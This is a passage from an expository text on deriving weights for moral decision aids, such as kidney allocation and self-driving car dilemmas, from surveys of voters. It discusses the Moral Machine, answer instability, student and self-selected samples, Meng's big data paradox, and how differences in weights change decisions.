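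In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording of the answer options. The first two mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that an equally accurate version of the third would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equality was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and 53.1% wanted the car to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Some of the drop may be due to the participants, since the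 second study used a convenience sample from an online marketplace.

The Moral Machine researchers also argued that visitors could have ignored age or gender. Each accident varied in at least two respects, so someone who thought gender irrelevant could have decided by the number of victims instead, and if millions had done so, the effect of gender would have vanished. This is a fair point against Bigman and Gray's forced questions, which varied one feature at a time and left nothing else to decide by. The 87.7% is therefore probably higher than a survey with many attributes would produce, and the Moral Machine data showed only a weak preference for saving women.

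The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after voting, had set a slider for each of the nine dimensions, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. For gender, fitness and two other dimensions, the most common setting was equality, which is consistent with the weak preferences in the votes. Visitors showed strong preferences on the sliders, as they had in their votes, for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally. The sliders and votes differed on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in their votes but set the slider to equality.

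The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear because each slider started at a position estimated from that visitor's own votes. The pattern held among visitors who had moved a given slider, but people often stay close to the starting position. Both methods still support leaving gender, fitness and status out of a car's weights. They disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the slider settings clearly favoured the young. Age was the most important attribute in the kidney votes, so the format of the question could change who gets a transplant.

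A survey can easily include an option for people who have no preference. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team put a coin-flip option on its kidney website for participants who saw no significant difference between two patients.

### When the same person answers differently

Most surveys of this kind question each voter once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes rearranged on the screen to make the repeats harder to recognise. The larger of the paper's two studies kept the 52 people who had answered at least 300 questions.

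People repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six. The best explanation in the data is that these were close calls. The nearer two patients' scores were under a voter's own fitted weights, the more often she switched between them. Misclicks do not explain the switching, because the software asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

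The standard model already allows for close calls, but not for a voter whose weights change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for both in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions with up to three days between them, and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, which would make these figures too low.

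Response instability means giving different answers to the same question, which limits how accurately a model can predict them. If a voter picks patient A 85% of the time she sees a certain pair, the best a model can do is always predict A, and it will be wrong 15% of the time. Model instability means that the pattern behind the answers changes, so a model that fits a person's answers well may be out of date within days. To measure it, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, had the models judge 10,000 random pairs, and calculated how much they agreed beyond chance.

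The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure and trained a small neural network on each person's own answers. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For people who were unstable on only one, the error rate was about 11 points lower than for the doubly unstable group, and it did not differ significantly between the two kinds of instability. The doubly unstable group's models also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

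It is less clear what a builder should do about a voter whose way of deciding changes. Many participants relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, in which case the builder should prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that builders often cannot tell which from choices alone, and that surveys need to collect people's reasons too. Averaging the raw weights without addressing this will tend to favour voters with simple rules over those who tried to take everything into account, because the standard model gives larger weights to more consistent voters, and people who used many attributes were less consistent.

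Instability also sets a benchmark for comparing groups of voters. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often two fitted models would choose the same patient, across every possible pair of patients. They compared models of the same person from different sessions, models of different people, and models of an artificial voter who followed one fixed rule without error.

| Models compared | Agreement in the smaller study | Agreement in the larger study |
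|---|---|---|
| One person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| A fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

Even the artificial voter appears to disagree with itself about one time in ten, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. Real people disagree with themselves more often than that, and only about five percentage points less often than they disagree with each other. That gap would probably be wider if both comparisons used the same amount of data, since the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and so contained less noise. Still, a lecturer who compares individual students' models with individual patients' models, and finds that they agree 80% of the time, has not yet found a difference between students and patients. She would first have to question some of the students twice to see how often they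 disagree with themselves.

### When the model does not fit the voter

The weights can misrepresent even a perfectly consistent voter who has every answer she wants, if she does not reason by adding up points. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. The participants imagined advising a hospital committee on who should receive a kidney and explained their choices aloud.

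Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute in ways that a constant weight cannot capture. One participant thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had children but did not want to weigh the suffering of one child against that of two. Her fitted weight will be too low for the first child and too high for the second. Several others cared about time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

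Other participants let a single attribute decide. Given the same difficult pair of patients, one participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the one who had waited longer. Some ignored small differences, or cared about dependents only if the patient was young. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said giving each attribute a weight was closest to what they did, but they could only say which attributes mattered more, not by how much. Four of the 20 changed their minds about an attribute during the interview, which suggests they were partly forming their views as they spoke.

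The simplest alternative to weights is a priority rule, as in "women and children first". The voter ranks the attributes, and the highest-ranked one on which two people differ settles the choice between them. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues compared such rules with other models on their Life Jacket dataset. They asked 673 online workers who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane, and each worker's rankings yielded 30 pairwise comparisons. Learned priority rules correctly predicted 62% of the answers not used in training, compared with 64% for a weighted sum and 65% for the best neural network.

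All of the models did poorly, given that a coin toss would score 50%, and a few dozen answers per person may be too few to separate them, so the result doesn't prove that people follow priority rules. The data do show that predictive accuracy gives a builder little help in choosing between two models that can disagree sharply in new cases. If a voter's rule puts age first, an aid that follows it gives the jacket to a child even when the jacket would barely improve the child's chances and would almost certainly save an adult. An aid based on a weighted sum would give it to the adult once the difference in benefit was large enough.

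Asking people directly for their priorities can give a different answer from inferring them from votes. Mohsin and colleagues had participants rate the importance of each attribute after voting. The order of these ratings correlated only weakly with the priority rule that best fitted the same person's choices (0.37 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). Participants rated gender and income as unimportant, yet for many of them the best-fitting rule put both ahead of the chances of survival. As with social status in the Moral Machine, the builder has to decide whether to treat the choice or the statement as the voter's value. When an attribute influenced people's choices but they say it shouldn't matter, there is a good case for following what they say, since few would want an aid to act on a prejudice they reject.

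Some values concern the whole pattern of decisions, and no single comparison can reveal them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as holding several priorities about how a rule should behave, and ask what each priority implies for one case when the rule's decisions in all other cases stay fixed. The implication is always the same for a priority such as saving the most life-years, but it depends on the other cases for a priority such as fair shares between groups. For example, a voter may want northern and southern patients to get equal numbers of kidneys. Whether the next kidney should go north then depends on where the others went, which a pairwise comparison does not show. The possibilities cancel out, and she answers exactly like someone who does not care about regions. Flanigan and Si prove that the priorities most dependent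 on other cases do not affect the answers, however many comparisons a voter completes.

This may partly explain why Bigman and Gray found such strong support for equality, since they asked about policies rather than individual accidents. In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

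Flanigan and Si also separate two reasons for failing to choose. A person is indifferent if none of her priorities favours either option by much. She is in conflict if strong priorities pull in opposite directions, as they might if a runaway trolley threatened her mother on one track and a thousand strangers on the other. The model keeps a running total of the evidence for each option. Suppose the totals are 0.45 and 0.40 for one pair of patients and 0.06 and 0.01 for another. The standard model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 for both pairs, so it predicts the same near-random answer. But the voter may find the first choice so grave that she can't make it, whereas she is nearly indifferent about the second.

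If the survey forces an answer, people who feel conflicted may choose by a favourite attribute or at random, and the answer will enter the model as a preference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting voters report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities, even when the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference. Real voters' reports may be less informative, because people can also choose "undecided" to get through a tedious survey quickly. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to state their priorities in words first, then using those statements to interpret their comparisons.

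### What the choice of attributes settles in advance

Designers can give an attribute weight just by including it in the comparisons. In the kidney interviews, participants were told how many hours a week each patient could work after the transplant, which most considered irrelevant. One had said that it should not matter, but when he saw it in a comparison, he began to use it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The Life Jacket survey listed each passenger's income, and some participants' choices followed it even though participants rated its importance low.

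Voters can still consider an attribute that a dilemma leaves out. Eight of the 20 people interviewed used age to estimate how long a patient would live with the new kidney. Freedman and colleagues showed their voters the patients' ages but not their life expectancies, so their score for youth may partly measure expected years of life. An aid that used the score would then penalise a 70-year-old for a short life expectancy even if her prospects were excellent. Interviewees also counted drinking against patients for different reasons, some because it might damage the new kidney and others because they blamed patients for their illness. The two groups could cast identical votes but would probably disagree about someone who had recovered from alcoholism years ago.

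Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg try to limit the designers' influence by asking the public which attributes should and should not count. Researchers then edit the list for clarity, add attributes that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the result. This is better than leaving the list to a programmer, but it does not settle what to do with attributes that divide the public. Twelve of the 20 people interviewed thought a patient's dependents were relevant, while others thought counting them was unfair to people without children. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm leaves dependents out, so having three small children has a weight of zero, and none of the 289 voters had a say in that.

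## What happens when the voters come from one course or campus

A university is probably the easiest place to find voters, because students are numerous, nearby and used to filling in questionnaires. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited theirs with posters and announcements on a Dutch university campus for *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They used the choices of 87 people to derive an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the actions open to an automated vehicle so that the vehicle can take the highest-scoring one.

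No published decision aid appears to take its weights from the votes of a single course, so the lecturer who builds an aid from her own students' answers is a hypothetical example. The campus study is the closest real case.

### How 87 people's choices became weights

Each dilemma described two actions the car could take, using six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how far the victim had caused the danger, whether the victim had already had the chance to live a full life, whether the car's action was legal, and environmental harm. Each attribute had four levels, so physical harm ran from none to death. Participants chose one of the two actions or chose to have the car do nothing. Each person answered 24 dilemmas picked at random from a set of 30. The researchers discarded two people's answers after checks for inattention, which left 87 people and 2,088 choices.

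In a pilot study with ten people, physical harm outweighed every other attribute. To see how those other attributes affected votes, Gros and colleagues never paired a severe outcome with a mild one. In 12 of the 30 dilemmas, which they called critical, both actions caused serious injury or death. In the other 18, neither caused more than a minor injury. The finished function always prefers a mild outcome to a severe one, and its weights matter only when both outcomes are mild or both are severe. The preference for mild outcomes is the function's most important rule, but it comes from the pilot and the researchers because the 87 voters never had to make that choice.

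The weights come from a multinomial logit model, which is similar to the Thurstone–Mosteller model but uses a slightly different curve. The researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone's critical choices and another to everyone's non-critical ones. Each weight compares one level of an attribute with a reference level, and a negative weight counts against the car choosing that outcome.

| What the car's action would involve | Weight in critical dilemmas | Weight in non-critical dilemmas |
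|---|---|---|
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| A victim with no responsibility for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| A victim who has lived very little of a full life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| A severe breach of the law by the car | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The weights favour younger people. In critical dilemmas, harming someone who had lived part of a full life had a weight of −1.77 relative to harming someone at the end of it. If nothing else differed, the model predicts that participants would spare the younger person about 85% of the time. This weight is larger in magnitude than the one for victims who had lived very little, and most of the voters had presumably lived part of a full life themselves. But the estimates are too uncertain to show that the voters put their own age group first.

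Some of the weights look doubtful even as a description of these 87 people. In critical dilemmas, death had a weight of −0.70 and serious injury one of +0.46. Every critical outcome involved one or the other, so only the gap of about 1.15 affects the ranking, and the plus sign does not mean that participants liked injuries. A severe breach of the law had a weight of −1.87. Taken at face value, these weights imply that the car should lawfully kill someone rather than seriously injure someone while committing a severe breach. Yet every participant said that a car should always consider physical harm, while only 13% said that it should always consider legality and 21% said that it never should. Gros and colleagues found that many of their estimates were too closely correlated for the model to separate them properly, and they dropped or merged several before testing its predictions.

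The simplified model correctly predicted an average of 63.8% of the choices between two actions across five tests, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers tested it on choices they had held back, but these came from the same sample, so even a perfect score would not show that the weights fit anyone off campus.

Agreement among the participants was low. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, researchers want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues read this mainly as a sign that people hold different values. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency, since some participants admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same dilemma again.

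### Students as representatives of society

The study's stated aim was to derive the function from people acting as "moral representatives of society". Of the participants, 80% were between 18 and 24, another 18% were under 35, and nobody was over 54. Only 8% mainly travelled by car, while 37% used public transport, 36% cycled and 19% walked.

The people missing from this sample have a stake in the attributes the students weighed. The age weights give less protection to people near the end of life, and no one close to that age voted. Older people may well agree that the young should come first, but this sample provides no evidence either way. Regular drivers might also see the car's legal duties differently from cyclists, who are usually outside the car.

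Gros and colleagues describe their target population in several ways. They refer to society in the title and aims, but when describing recruitment they call students the target demographic, chosen to keep age, education and digital literacy fairly uniform. In the discussion, they say that the function represents the central tendency of university students, and a few paragraphs later that the data reflect the preferences of a Dutch population. "University students" is the most defensible description, but even that is broader than the sample, which consisted of people who answered a poster on one campus.

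The researchers acknowledge most of the limits, including that the results may not generalise beyond similar groups, that the dilemmas were hypothetical and presented only in text, and that the model leaves out interactions between attributes, such as a victim's blame mattering less when the victim is a child. They also doubt that people of similar age and education necessarily share moral values, and they leave open whose preferences should guide a car when there is no consensus. They next plan to show people the function's decisions and ask whether wider society finds them acceptable. This could catch some bad weights if they recruit those people from outside the original campus.

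### Why more students do not help

Suppose a town of 100,000 people wants an aid for ranking patients, and 10% of its residents resemble the students in the lecturer's course. On average, these residents give a patient's youth a weight of 0.8, and everyone else gives it 0.4. The town's average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. A survey of the course would give an average of about 0.80, whether 100 students answer or 1,000.

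The error is the share of the population that had no chance to answer, multiplied by the gap between the people who could answer and those who could not:

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.36

The formula does not include the number of students. An error of this size can change who gets treated. If one patient is younger by one unit and another has waited long enough to add 0.6 to her score, the course's weight puts the younger patient first, while the town's weight puts the other first.

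A larger class reduces random error, which can make the result look more accurate than it is. If individual weights within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90 with 100 students and from 0.77 to 0.83 with 1,000. Neither interval includes the true figure of 0.44. The average from fifty residents chosen by lottery would typically fall within about 0.07 of it.

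The bias would disappear if the rest of the town agreed with the students, and it would be tiny if the rest gave youth a weight of 0.78. But the lecturer cannot tell from the students' answers whether either is true, so she would have to ask some of the other residents.

### Large samples that select themselves

Visitors to the Moral Machine were not confined to one campus, but they selected themselves, and self-selection can do the same damage. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is exactly the product of three terms:

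sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who responded, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population. The correlation between whether a person responded and the answer she would give is ρ. It is zero if the average answer is the same for people who responded and people who didn't.

| | 100 students answer | 1,000 students answer |
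|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| √((N − n)/n) | 31.6 | 9.95 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Error (the product of the three) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the town example, the larger class reduces the second term by more than two thirds. But the extra voters all come from the group with high weights, so the correlation rises enough to cancel that reduction, and the error stays the same. If the town drew its sample by lottery, the correlation would typically be about 0.003, which is 1 divided by the square root of the town's population. The typical error for 100 people would then be 0.05.

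Another way to express this result is the effective sample size, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is about two for both versions of the course, so the lecturer would learn as much about the town's average from two residents chosen at random as from her 1,000 students.

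Statisticians also use an older effective sample size, due to Leslie Kish, which a builder could easily quote by mistake. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's version measures only the precision lost when respondents are weighted unequally and does not measure any remaining selection bias. A lecturer who gave extra weight to her few older students could report a reassuring Kish figure while most of the bias remained.

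Meng's own example is a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, in which he estimated the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump at about −0.005. Even a correlation this small makes the answers of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. He calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the idea to the 2024 election. If a poll always reaches the same fraction of the population and the correlation stays the same, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size.

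The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the votes of 1.3 million visitors has the same weakness, though nobody knows how severe it is. If the target population is the world's roughly six billion people aged 15 or over, and the correlation for some attribute is as small as in Meng's election example, the visitors' average would be off by about a third of a standard deviation and their effective sample size would be about nine. The real correlation could be much smaller, or larger, and would differ between attributes.

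*Big data, big problems* (2021) responds to researchers who had used Meng's identity to show that two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were more biased than a much smaller poll. The paper objects that the framework leaves out every source of survey error except sampling, and shows little about whether a survey can track trends. Both points apply to decision aids. Meng's correlation would not reveal a misleading question, such as one that forces people to choose between men and women. And a lecturer who polls each year's class in the same way might detect a real change in students' opinions, even if the students' average never matches the town's. But an aid needs the average itself to be right, because the weight enters the score directly.

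### Many answers from few people

A data set can also look large because each person answered many questions. The 2,088 choices in the Dutch study came from 87 people. In the Life Jacket data of Mohsin and colleagues, 673 people each ranked twelve pairs of passengers, four sets of three and one set of four. Those 17 rankings per person produced 20,190 comparisons in total, because ranking four passengers, for example, is one judgement but adds six comparisons to the data.

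Asking each person more questions measures that person's views more precisely but gives no information about anyone else's. Suppose that people's true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that estimating each person's weight from 24 answers leaves an error of about 0.5. With 87 people, the standard error of the average weight is 0.076. If everyone answers twice as many dilemmas, it falls to 0.066, and no number of extra dilemmas would bring it below 0.054. Recruiting 87 more people of the same kind, with 24 answers each, also brings it down to 0.054.

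A standard multinomial logit fit treats each choice as independent evidence, even when the same person made several of them. Many of the attribute weights in the campus study have p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a thousand tries. If Gros and colleagues fitted the model in the standard way, those p-values are probably too small, because each person contributed up to 24 related choices. Even a very small p-value supports conclusions only about people like those in the sample.

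### How students differ from other people

The arithmetic assumes that students differ from everyone else, and that assumption needs evidence. The best-known warning about narrow samples is *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) by the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan. They argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about humans in general from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. These people were often unusual by world standards, and American students also differed from other Americans on some measures.

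WEIRD has since become a routine caveat. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a survey on trade-offs in automated decision systems, states that its participants are WEIRD and do not represent the world's population. This caveat is useful to readers, but it does not change the estimates.

Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, compared students with the general public in 59 countries on 12 measures of personality and attitudes. Some differences were substantial, but they followed no consistent pattern, and two cultural variables that researchers often use did not explain them. Hanel and Vione conclude that students differ from the public mostly at random. A builder therefore cannot subtract a fixed difference to correct for using students, and the lecturer in the town example could not learn from other towns whether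 her 0.80 is too high or too low.

Hanel and Vione also found that students vary as much among themselves as the general population does, although researchers usually assume that students are more alike. This fits the low agreement among the Dutch participants. But a group can contain the full range of opinions and still have the wrong average, as in the town example, where the students' weights are as spread out as everyone else's. Variety on a campus is therefore not enough reason for a builder to treat it as a small copy of society. Hanel and Vione did not study moral dilemmas, so their results are only indirect evidence about the weights of a decision aid.

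*Moral Judgement along the Academic Training* compared students of psychology, medicine and economics, and found that the school in which they were enrolled was the main factor in their moral decisions. Psychology students showed the most moral sensitivity, and economics students tended to show less. If an economics lecturer and a psychology lecturer on the same campus gave their own students the same survey, they could get different weights, and each might describe the result as the students' view.

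Even a random sample of one university's students may not represent students in general. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a review of opinions about drugs that healthy people take to improve their concentration, found that most studies had asked students. It warns that random sampling at particular universities can still bias the overall picture, because use of these drugs differs between colleges.

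### What a course does to its voters

A course changes the views of the students it recruits as voters. The closest example is MyBioethics, a Finnish mobile app that teaches bioethics and collects votes on dilemmas for research. Janhonen, Värttö and Saxén (2024) report in *MyBioethics* that teachers had used the app in three university courses for first- and second-year students. According to the Kone Foundation, which helped to fund the app, one course that used it was at the Faculty of Medicine and Health Technology in Tampere. The votes do not feed a decision aid, but they show how teaching and polling can be mixed.

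Users of the app go through a lesson of ten or more slides before they vote. After each vote they see how everyone else voted, which could influence their next answer. Janhonen and colleagues acknowledge that combining teaching with research primes people, so that what they have just read affects their answers. They expect this to distort the results but not to make them worthless. Users also choose their own lessons, and 296 people had completed the dilemmas on patients' autonomy but only 14 had completed those on psychedelics. According to the MyBioethics website, the large share of Finnish students also gives the data a high risk of bias.

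Research on how ethics teaching affects students' judgements has mixed results. In *Moral Judgement along the Academic Training*, medical students' moral sensitivity stayed stable over their studies, while psychology students' declined. *Components related to ethical decision making in medical science students* surveyed 1,235 students at the Alborz University of Medical Sciences. Those who had passed more clinical courses scored higher on ethical decision-making, with a path coefficient (a measure of the strength of an association) of 0.54. Those who had studied for more semesters scored slightly lower (−0.11). These associations may partly reflect age or which students drop out. A lecturer can't use them to predict which way her own course will shift the weights.

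Teaching may improve the votes. Students who have spent a term on organ allocation know that dialysis is not a cure, and their answers may be closer to considered judgements than those of online workers who spend 15 seconds on a choice. That is a fair argument for giving voters information, but a lecturer also chooses the readings, decides how much time each objection gets, and may have a well-known view of her own. If she collects votes at the end of term, the weights partly encode her syllabus. She could poll the class before the first lecture and after the last one and publish both sets of weights. This would at least show how far the class had moved, though some of the movement would be ordinary instability in students' answers.

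The lecturer's authority is a separate problem. Students find it harder to refuse a survey from the person who will grade their exam than to ignore a poster, even when she says the survey is optional. Those who take part may give the answers they think she wants, particularly if the survey records their names. A voluntary vote reduces the pressure, but the weights then come from the keenest students. Requiring everyone enrolled to vote would avoid that selection, but students could no longer refuse. It would help if someone else collected the answers anonymously once the grades were final.

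*Participatory, not Punitive* (2026) describes workshops in which students in a graduate design studio wrote recommendations for rules on the use of AI in their studies. The organisers had students lead the sessions and kept teachers out, because they wanted candid accounts, including of misuse. A student who votes on dilemmas about kidney patients probably feels less pressure to hold back, since those opinions are less risky to reveal than cheating.

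### When student votes are good enough

Gros and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one in several respects. The pilot showed that people were confused when a victim suffered severe physical harm but hardly any distress, so the researchers removed such combinations. The main study showed that 87 people could complete 24 dilemmas with six attributes without obvious fatigue, and that the model needed fewer parameters. A later team can use these lessons whoever its voters are, but it should still test the questions on other people first. The researchers deliberately recruited a digitally literate group, and a task that suits students may be too hard for someone who left school at 16.

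Student samples can also be adequate for studying how variables relate to each other. Janhonen and colleagues look for links between users' dispositions and their votes, for example whether people who feel close to nature are more likely to oppose a market in organs. They argue that differences in age or background should distort such links only modestly, because the dispositions are fairly stable. That may be too optimistic. Even if they are right, knowing these links does not help someone building an aid, who needs to know how much an attribute should count and for whom.

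The case for student votes is strongest when students are the target population. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) asked students to compare six concerns about AI in universities, including privacy, fairness and accuracy. Each student compared all 15 possible pairs, and the study fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. The kidney study used the same method, but here the voters are among the people the technology would affect most.

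A single course can also vote on its own rules. In a study of *PolicyCraft* (2024), a system that helps groups write policies together, classes voted on how students could use AI in their coursework. In one group, 14 policies won majority support and five did not. One of the 14 let students use AI on coding assignments if they verified any large chunk of code it produced.

*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) is an instructor's account of a class discussion of how professors should use AI in teaching. Of the 46 students enrolled, 44 were present, so there was almost no coverage bias. The students asked for a right to appeal any AI-given grade without penalty. The instructor responded by letting an AI model score the in-class exercises and write feedback, while the official grade depended only on whether a student had handed the work in. Some students may have held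 back because the instructor had structured the task and controlled their grades. But the rules applied to the instructor and the students who wrote them, and the class roster included nearly everyone with a claim to be counted. Next year's students are not on that roster, and the rules will apply to them too unless the instructor runs the exercise again.

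## How far results differ between populations

Students and townspeople can weight attributes differently and still give a kidney to the same patient. Two populations can differ in the size of their weights, in how they rank the attributes, and in the decisions their weights produce. Only the decisions affect patients, but most studies report weights or rankings. A builder who wants to know how much the choice of voters matters therefore has to work out how different weights affect decisions.

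### From weights to decisions

Take two aids that add up weighted attributes, one with weights w and the other with weights v. The difference between the two options in a case, x_A − x_B, is an arrow that points in some direction, and an aid recommends A when that arrow lies within 90 degrees of its own weights. The arrows on which the two aids disagree fill two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between w and v. If cases vary evenly in all directions, then

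share of cases with different recommendations = θ / π, where cos θ = w·v / (|w| |v|)

The angle is in radians, and π radians is 180 degrees, so two aids whose weights lie 30 degrees apart disagree in one case in six. The overall size of the weights makes no difference, so a group whose weights are all twice as large as another's, perhaps because its members answered more consistently, gets the same recommendations.

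In the pantry example, the director's and the driver's weights are 53 degrees apart, so the two would disagree on about 30% of donations. The driver's and the dispatcher's weights are only 6 degrees apart, so they would disagree on about 3%.

Whether two groups rank the attributes in the same order is a poor guide to how often their decisions will agree. These invented weights on two attributes show that groups can almost always agree despite ranking the attributes differently, and can often disagree even when their rankings are identical.

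| First group | Second group | Same order? | Angle | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | No | 2° | 1% |
| 1.00 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.95 | Yes | 41° | 23% |

Real cases rarely vary evenly in all directions. Some attributes vary more than others, and an attribute on which all options are alike cannot cause a disagreement. Attributes also tend to go together. Suppose that the poorer of two pantries is usually the more distant one, with a correlation of 0.5. The director and the driver then disagree about 45% of donations, because more cases force a choice between need and distance. If the poorer pantry is usually the nearer one, with a correlation of −0.5, they disagree about 18%. (Both figures assume that the differences between pantries follow a bell curve. To get them, one rescales the attributes so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, then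 measures the angle.)

When there are more than two options, the aids' first choices differ more often than the formula predicts. Other rules can make the weights matter less, as in the kidney exchange, where votes only break ties. A builder who has records of past cases can avoid these assumptions by running both aids on the records and counting how often their recommendations differ. She should also compare two sets of weights from the same voters this way, because unstable answers alone produce some disagreement.

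### The Moral Machine

The largest comparison of populations uses data from the website whose votes Noothigattu and colleagues turned into a model for a car. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers opened the website in June 2016, translated it from English into nine languages, and let visitors share summaries of their choices on social networks. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people had taken part.

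A session consisted of 13 accidents in which a car with failed brakes would kill one of two groups. Twelve accidents covered six comparisons, with two for each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit people, and people of high or low social status. The remaining accident was entirely random. The website also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, which brought the number of comparisons to nine.

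For each comparison, the researchers calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters with an attribute than characters without it, averaged over everything else. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors saved the younger group about three times in four. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. They favoured women, athletes and executives less strongly, and had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues explain in the paper's accepted manuscript that the "status" comparison was only between executives and homeless people.

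About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six traits reversed a preference or changed one by as much as 0.1. Men were less inclined than women to spare women, but on average they still favoured sparing women. The published article gives this gender effect as 0.06% and the manuscript as 0.06 percentage points. Both figures probably refer to a coefficient of 0.06, or six percentage points.

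These small effects are the best evidence that a lecturer's students would produce weights similar to the town's. If age and education hardly affect people's answers, a young and educated sample does less harm. However, the researchers compared only people who had found the website and played it, and a retired person in that group may have more in common with a student in it than with other retired people. Small differences between group averages also do not mean that individuals agree, as the Dutch students' answers showed.

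Countries differed in more noticeable ways. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 visitors, described each by its nine preferences, and used an algorithm that groups similar countries together. It produced three clusters:

- a Western cluster with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan
- a Southern cluster with Latin America, France and some places with French influence

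The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also strongly favoured women and fit people, and cared less than other visitors about putting humans before pets.

Comparing clusters can make these differences look larger than they are, because the comparison shows how far each cluster is from the average country. On the original scale, the researchers plotted countries' preference for the young on an axis marked from 0.4 to 0.6, and their preference for women on one marked from 0 to 0.3. Visitors from nearly every country favoured women, so countries differed mainly in how strongly their visitors did so.

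Differences in the strength of preferences can still change decisions. If a country at one end of both axes put a weight of 0.6 on youth and 0 on being a woman, and another put 0.4 and 0.3, their weight vectors would be 37 degrees apart. Their cars would then make different choices in about one accident in five, if only age and gender varied.

A country's answers also correlated with independent measures of its culture and economy. Visitors from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (a correlation of 0.5), and those from economically unequal countries favoured high-status people more (0.41). The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its answers differed from American ones (0.49). Awad and colleagues take such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable even though the visitors selected themselves. The correlations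 suggest that the website recorded real differences between countries, but they are weak evidence of how strong a preference is in any one country, because they would also appear if visitors everywhere were unusual in the same way.

### What the census check can show

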